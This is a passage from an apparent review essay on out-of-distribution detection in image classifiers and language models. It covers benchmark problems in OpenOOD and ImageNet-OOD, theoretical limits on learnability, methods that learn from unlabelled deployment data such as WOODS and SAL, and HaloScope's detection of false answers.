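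The choice of OOD set can matter more than the choice of score. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues tested ten post-hoc scores on a single ImageNet-1k network. Nearest neighbours was the worst score on iNaturalist, but its AUROC of 83.8% was still higher than the best result on SSB-hard, 77.2%. SSB-hard consists of classes closely related to the training classes. On Textures, nearest neighbours came third with 96.0%. An author who tested it only on Textures could fairly report an excellent method, but would probably have abandoned it after testing only on iNaturalist.

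Part of the difficulty is that some images are more unfamiliar than others. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), by the same group, sorts images into eight levels by how far their content is from ImageNet-1k. Most detectors gained nearly 40 points of AUROC between the nearest level and the farthest. The same detector can therefore seem much better on one benchmark than on another if the two differ in what they count as unfamiliar.

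### OpenOOD and the problems it leaves

Li, Sun and Du co-authored both versions of OpenOOD, the field's main attempt to make evaluation consistent. The first version put 35 methods and nine benchmarks into one codebase. Yang and colleagues complained that some papers reported results only on datasets where their method did well, and that even papers using the same benchmark prepared the images differently.

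The first version also had problems. Its ImageNet test included Species and ImageNet-O, which Yang and colleagues described as carefully curated. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found that 57.0% of the Species images and 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images contained classes the model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the first version's training outliers shared classes with its OOD test images, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

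OpenOOD v1.5 specifies the familiar data, the near-OOD and far-OOD test sets, and the images for tuning. The OOD images for tuning come from classes that don't appear in the test, which prevents anyone from choosing settings on the test data. Zhang and colleagues, including Li, cite ODIN, her own first method, as an example of that practice. On the smaller benchmarks, v1.5 averages results over three training runs. A public leaderboard and a short evaluation script make it easier for others to add results.

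The benchmark includes about 40 methods, and none ranks first on every test. On ImageNet-1k with a ResNet-50, ASH came first, with an AUROC of 78.17% on near-OOD images and 95.74% on far-OOD ones. ReAct was second on both, with 77.38% and 93.67%. Both methods scored below MSP on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour score had the best near-OOD AUROC of any post-hoc method on CIFAR-10, at 90.64%, but its 71.10% on ImageNet-1k was about 5 points below MSP's. Rankings on small images therefore predicted rankings on large ones poorly, as Huang and Li had warned.

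MOS, one of Li's own methods, also did poorly on OpenOOD. Its AUROC was 72.85% on near-OOD images and 82.75% on far-OOD ones, below MSP's 76.02% and 85.23%. The original MOS paper had reported an average AUROC more than 10 points above MSP's, but with different networks and mostly different test sets. Li's co-authorship of OpenOOD could raise doubts about whether it favours her methods, but results like this one are evidence against that.

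Progress on ImageNet-1k has also been slow for near-OOD images. ASH's AUROC is only about 2 points higher than MSP's on these images, compared with more than 10 points higher on far-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers had designed and tested their methods mainly on far-OOD data.

Detectors did much worse when Zhang and colleagues expanded the test to include covariate-shifted images of the trained classes, such as blurred photographs and drawings, and counted them as familiar. The near-OOD AUROC of most methods on ImageNet-1k dropped by more than 10 points. MSP went from 76.02% to 60.79%. MOS, which did poorly on the standard test, had the smallest drop, to 66.17%.

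Several problems remain in v1.5. Its ImageNet tests drop Places, Species and ImageNet-O and add NINCO, but they keep Textures and add SSB-hard. SSB-hard is one of two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1k, so it makes up half of the near-OOD average, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found classes the network was trained on in 41.6% of its images. Long and colleagues still think SSB-hard is well worth further research. They trained a simple classifier on half of its images, using the network's features, and it separated the rest from ImageNet-1k with an AUROC of 96.8%, far better than any of the ten scores did. That gap may overstate what detectors are missing, because a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn differences between the two image collections that would help it separate even the images that contain trained classes.

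For ImageNet, OpenOOD v1.5 classifies datasets as near-OOD or far-OOD by how well existing detectors perform on them, because 1,000 varied classes make it hard to judge closeness by meaning. A dataset could therefore change category as detectors improve. A common benchmark also helps only if researchers use it. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern, even after the first version of OpenOOD came out.

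The benchmark covers only image classification, and some methods required too much computation to run on ImageNet. As a result, Zhang and colleagues could test VOS only on the smaller classification sets, not on object detection, its main purpose. On those sets, it performed about as well as the plain energy score.

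## Do the scores work on the shifts that deployed systems meet?

A deployed classifier receives images of new classes, but also images of the classes it was trained on, taken in bad light, from odd angles or with unfamiliar cameras. Most OOD benchmarks mix the two kinds of change, because their OOD images come from other datasets and differ from the training data in both class and style. A detector can do well on these benchmarks by detecting either difference.

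### New classes or new appearances

To separate the effects of new classes and new styles, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built ImageNet-OOD, a test set of new classes in a familiar style. It contains 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21k. They removed every class that contains or belongs to an ImageNet-1k class, left out living things because ImageNet's categories for them overlap, and chose the final classes by hand.

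They then ran nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, for MSP and three scores from Sharon Li's papers. OpenImage-O is an older test set from a different source. In the last column, the familiar images are sketches of classes the networks were trained on.

| Score | Photos vs OpenImage-O | Photos vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
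| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 39.9 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 36.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 |

Energy's lead over MSP shrinks from 3 points to 0.1 when the unfamiliar images share ImageNet's style. None of the eight newer scores beats MSP by more than 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD. In the sketch column, all four scores usually ranked a drawing of a trained class as less familiar than a photograph of an untrained one, and nearest neighbours did so in nearly three pairs out of four. ReAct's low averages may partly reflect its settings, which Yang and colleagues took from the original work.

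They also give the example of one ostrich photograph, which MSP, energy and ReAct all initially ranked as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After a zoom, the network still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked the photograph above 95.3% of the OOD images, but energy ranked it above 83.7% and ReAct above only 61.4%. One photograph is weak evidence, but a larger comparison showed a similar pattern. When the researchers matched images by their visual distance from ImageNet-1k, energy and ReAct detected artistic renderings of trained classes as OOD more easily than images of new classes.

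The oddest result came from networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so detectors that use it should perform at chance, with an AUROC of about 50%. They did on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred photographs and accept noisy ones.

Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already found that detectors often flagged images of trained classes as out-of-distribution after a rotation or a common kind of image damage. In their example, a factory would expect the same answer for a screw and a rotated screw. They proposed scaling each feature vector to length 1. This is a partial remedy at best, because the nearest-neighbour score already includes that step and still did badly on sketches.

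Some users do want a detector to flag a strange-looking image of a trained class, because the classifier may get it wrong. Yang and colleagues tested this goal by counting an image as familiar only if the network classified it correctly. MSP came first in all five comparisons. On ImageNet-1k against ImageNet-OOD it reached 86.9%, compared with 83.1% for energy and 65.7% for ReAct. One newer score had a small advantage on new classes, which the researchers traced to the higher values it gave to images of trained classes that the network had misclassified. A detector like that does better on a standard benchmark but lets more of the classifier's mistakes through.

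Work on post-hoc scores has continued since these 2023 experiments, and relying on one signal is still a problem. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested detectors on images that an attacker had altered slightly to change the classifier's answer. Several established scores performed close to chance on at least one of four networks, and the network differed from score to score. Their own detector combines energy with measures of how near the prediction is to flipping and how much it changes when the image is mirrored or cropped. It had the best average AUROC on all four networks, though the attacks were designed to fool only the classifier, not the detector.

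### The wrong-question argument

Yucen Lily Li (not Sharon Li), Lu and colleagues at New York University and Capital One made a more sweeping criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). They argue that no adjustment to the scores or benchmarks can fix the underlying problem, which is that a classifier learns the features that tell its own classes apart and is not trained to learn what separates those classes from everything else.

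In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then tested on dogs. It classified the three trained classes with about 95% accuracy, but its training had never required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the trained classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

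A related problem with logit scores is that they measure the network's uncertainty about which trained class an input belongs to, and an input can be ambiguous without being unfamiliar. Many ImageNet-1k photographs show objects from several trained classes, which makes the network's predictions uncertain. Logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The network's confidence was also as high for striped textures, which belong to no trained class, as for familiar images. Across 14 networks, the average FPR95 of the logit scores was above 60%.

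The New York group agrees that larger networks help by learning more features. To estimate how much error would remain, they trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. Even with a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points short of 100%. Existing detectors did worse, partly because they used features irrelevant to the task. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and plants, so choosing the right directions would require knowing what the unfamiliar inputs would be.

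The argument convincingly shows that ordinary training does not guarantee reliable detection, but it is less convincing as a forecast of how often detectors will fail. A network with three classes can ignore almost everything about a dog, but one that must distinguish 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, has to learn far more. Some scores now accept only about 1% of the iNaturalist plants as familiar, even though the training objective did not require the network to recognise them as unfamiliar.

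The 5% figure is also an estimate, not a strict limit. A more flexible classifier might lower it by finding differences that a linear one misses. As in the similar test on SSB-hard, the classifier might also have used accidental differences between the collections, in which case the true figure is higher.

One of the group's language tests counts it as a failure when a detector accepts examples that many users would want accepted. The test ran a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another on SNLI, a different dataset for the same task. Detectors using logit scores accepted more than 95% of the SNLI examples. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model can still answer correctly, and a user who cares only about semantic shift would not want these examples flagged.

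### Rare events and false alarms

Even a detector with excellent benchmark results can be hard to use if OOD inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them while raising false alarms on 5% of the rest. It flags 95 OOD inputs and 495 others, so only 16% of its alarms are correct.

This detector has an FPR95 of 5%, better than most of the ImageNet results above. Lowering its FPR95 to zero would hardly help. Only 100 of 595 alarms (17%) would be right, because the threshold would still reject 5% of ID inputs by definition. For half the alarms to be right at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1%, and FPR95 doesn't measure performance at that rate. AUROC doesn't account for rarity either, since it compares one ID input with one OOD input.

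Whether 495 false alarms matter depends on what the system does after an alarm. A clinic might accept rechecking 590 out of 10,000 scans, but a car that braked hard at every alarm would be dangerous. The proportion of unfamiliar inputs matters just as much. If one in ten inputs were unfamiliar, the same detector would be right in 950 of 1,400 alarms, or 68%.

### When detection can be learned

Sharon Li had worked on the limits of detection before the New York critique appeared. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the theory from their prize-winning 2022 paper. They ask whether an algorithm that sees only familiar examples can approach the best possible detector as its training set grows. Formally, detection is learnable if some algorithm A satisfies

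E[R_D(A(S)) − inf_h R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows,

for every combination D of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. Here S is a sample of n familiar examples, A(S) is the detector that the algorithm builds from them, and R_D is its expected error. The term inf_h R_D(h) is the lowest error that any available detector could achieve.

If familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap, no algorithm meets this standard in general. For example, suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all test inputs are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar ones lie between 2 and 3, the best detector accepts everything from 0 to 1 and makes no mistakes. If they lie between 0 and ½, the best detector flags everything in that range and is wrong a quarter of the time. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't determine which detector to build,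 however much training data it has.

Fang and colleagues prove that, for ordinary fully connected networks, detection is learnable even without overlap if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically qualify, because each pixel can take only a limited number of values, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee may mean little in practice. The theory is more encouraging about far-OOD images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training data. Fang and colleagues conclude that researchers should design different algorithms for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere.

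Their theory supports part of the New York argument, that familiar data alone can't settle what counts as unfamiliar. But it also identifies conditions under which detection works, so "fundamentally flawed" is too strong a verdict on the whole approach. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call the earlier theoretical results highly pessimistic and show that several of the negative ones become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, which doesn't require the same rate of learning in every case.

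### Learning from the inputs a system receives

A deployed system can collect examples of unknown inputs when familiar data can't show what they look like. Three methods that Sharon Li co-developed, WOODS, SCONE and SAL, train on the unlabelled inputs that a classifier receives in use. They address the lack of information that the New York critique centres on, but they appeared between 2022 and 2024, so they are not replies to it.

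WOODS comes from Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*. It assumes that the unlabelled inputs are a mixture:

P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out,

where π is the unknown share of OOD inputs. WOODS trains the network to accept as few of the unlabelled inputs as possible, under two constraints. It may flag only a small share of the labelled ID examples, and its classification accuracy must stay close to that of an ordinary classifier.

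The constraints make up for the missing labels. Suppose 10% of the unlabelled mixture is OOD (π = 10%) and the detector must accept 95% of familiar inputs. The familiar inputs it accepts then make up 85.5% of the mixture (0.9 × 95%). Accepting 60% of the OOD inputs as well brings the total accepted to 91.5%, while accepting 10% of them brings it to 86.5%. Because the familiar portion is held fixed, the network can lower the total only by rejecting more OOD inputs.

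This reasoning holds only if the familiar inputs in the mixture look like the labelled ones. If the labelled photographs are sharp and the deployed camera is blurry, the network can lower its total by flagging blur, the same mistake that existing scores made in the ImageNet-OOD experiments. SCONE, which Li published with Haoyue Bai and others in 2023, is meant to prevent this. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, describes it as an extension of WOODS that also allows covariate-shifted images of trained classes in the mixture. It adds an energy margin to stop the detector from rejecting them.

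SAL, short for Separate And Learn, picks out likely outliers explicitly. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use gradients for this. An input's gradient describes how the network's weights would have to change to fit that input better. The method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID images and compute the average gradient over them, ḡ.
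2. For each unlabelled image, treat the classifier's own prediction as the label, compute the gradient gᵢ, and subtract ḡ.
3. Find the single direction v along which these differences are largest overall.
4. Score each image by τᵢ = ⟨gᵢ − ḡ, v⟩², the square of its difference along v.
5. Keep the images that score above a threshold as candidate outliers. The threshold is set so that about 95% of ID images fall below it.
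6. Train an OOD classifier to tell the labelled ID images from the candidates.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, SAL's FPR95 averaged 1.88% over five OOD datasets, compared with 7.80% for WOODS and 42.81% for ASH, the best of the methods that used no unlabelled data. With textures as the outliers, SAL's FPR95 was still only 5.73%, even though its filtering missed 30% of the outliers and wrongly selected 3.7% of the familiar images. At those rates, if one unlabelled image in ten is an outlier, about a third of the images it selects are familiar ones.

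These figures come from a favourable set-up. To test detection of house numbers, for example, Du and colleagues mixed images from the same house-number dataset into the unlabelled training data. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call this the stationary setting, and both papers also include tests in which the test outliers differ from the training ones. The stationary setting is realistic for some deployments. A wildlife camera beside a farm will photograph the same cows every week, even if cows aren't among the species it is meant to identify, and a detector that learns about them from last month's pictures will be useful next month. Good results in this setting give much less reason for confidence about an animal that appears only once.

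Yucen Lily Li and colleagues tested a simpler method with the same weakness. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines and added an "unseen" class of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the unseen class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to any of the outlier examples. WOODS and SAL have an advantage over this method because their outliers come from where the system operates, but they still can't learn from events that haven't happened yet.

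Shah tested WOODS outside the usual benchmarks, on photographs of apple leaves that were healthy or had one of four diseases. Half of the unlabelled training data came from ImageNet-O, and the test outliers were cars, textures and flowers. WOODS accepted 84.7% of the flowers as in-distribution, compared with 21.2% for a network fine-tuned with the energy loss on known outliers. Training WOODS was also unstable in early runs, where one of its penalty terms grew until validation accuracy fell by 20%, and Shah had to cap the term.

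This is weak evidence about real orchards, because the outliers are stock image collections and none shows an unknown leaf disease, the case a grower would care about most. Shah also gives two figures for MSP's AUROC on flowers, 41.5% and 58%. They add up to almost 100%, which suggests that the score's sign was reversed in one of the calculations, so comparisons with MSP are unreliable. The comparison with the fine-tuned network is more useful. That network's training outliers also came from ImageNet-O, so the mismatch between training and test outliers can't by itself explain why WOODS did so much worse.

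### From unfamiliar images to false answers

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. L&S Magazine wrote in its profile of Li that researchers can't improve language models by simply porting advances from image classifiers. Li herself commented on one obstacle, the secrecy around training data: "That makes research harder, determining what the model doesn't know." When a company doesn't disclose its training data, nobody outside it can say exactly which text is in-distribution for the model, whereas the ten classes of CIFAR-10 are public.

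Some of the older problem carries over. The title of a 2023 paper by Li, Rheeya Uppaal and Junjie Hu describes pre-trained language models as "near perfect" at out-of-domain detection, or recognising text from an unfamiliar domain. Recognising a false answer is a different task, and it has become more central to Li's work. The research summary on Li's university page doesn't list OOD detection as a separate question or discuss the New York critique.

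*HaloScope* (2024) applies SAL's two steps to a language model's unlabelled answers, which it treats as a mixture of true and false ones. It looks for structure in the model's internal representations of those answers, rather than for an informative direction among gradients as SAL does. Because the answers don't need labels, people don't have to check thousands of them by hand. The paper reports better results than rival methods on several question-answering datasets and model families.

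HaloScope also inherits SAL's main uncertainty. A classifier trained on answers to one kind of question may work less well on answers to another kind, and the paper leaves shifts between the unlabelled answers and the test data to future work.
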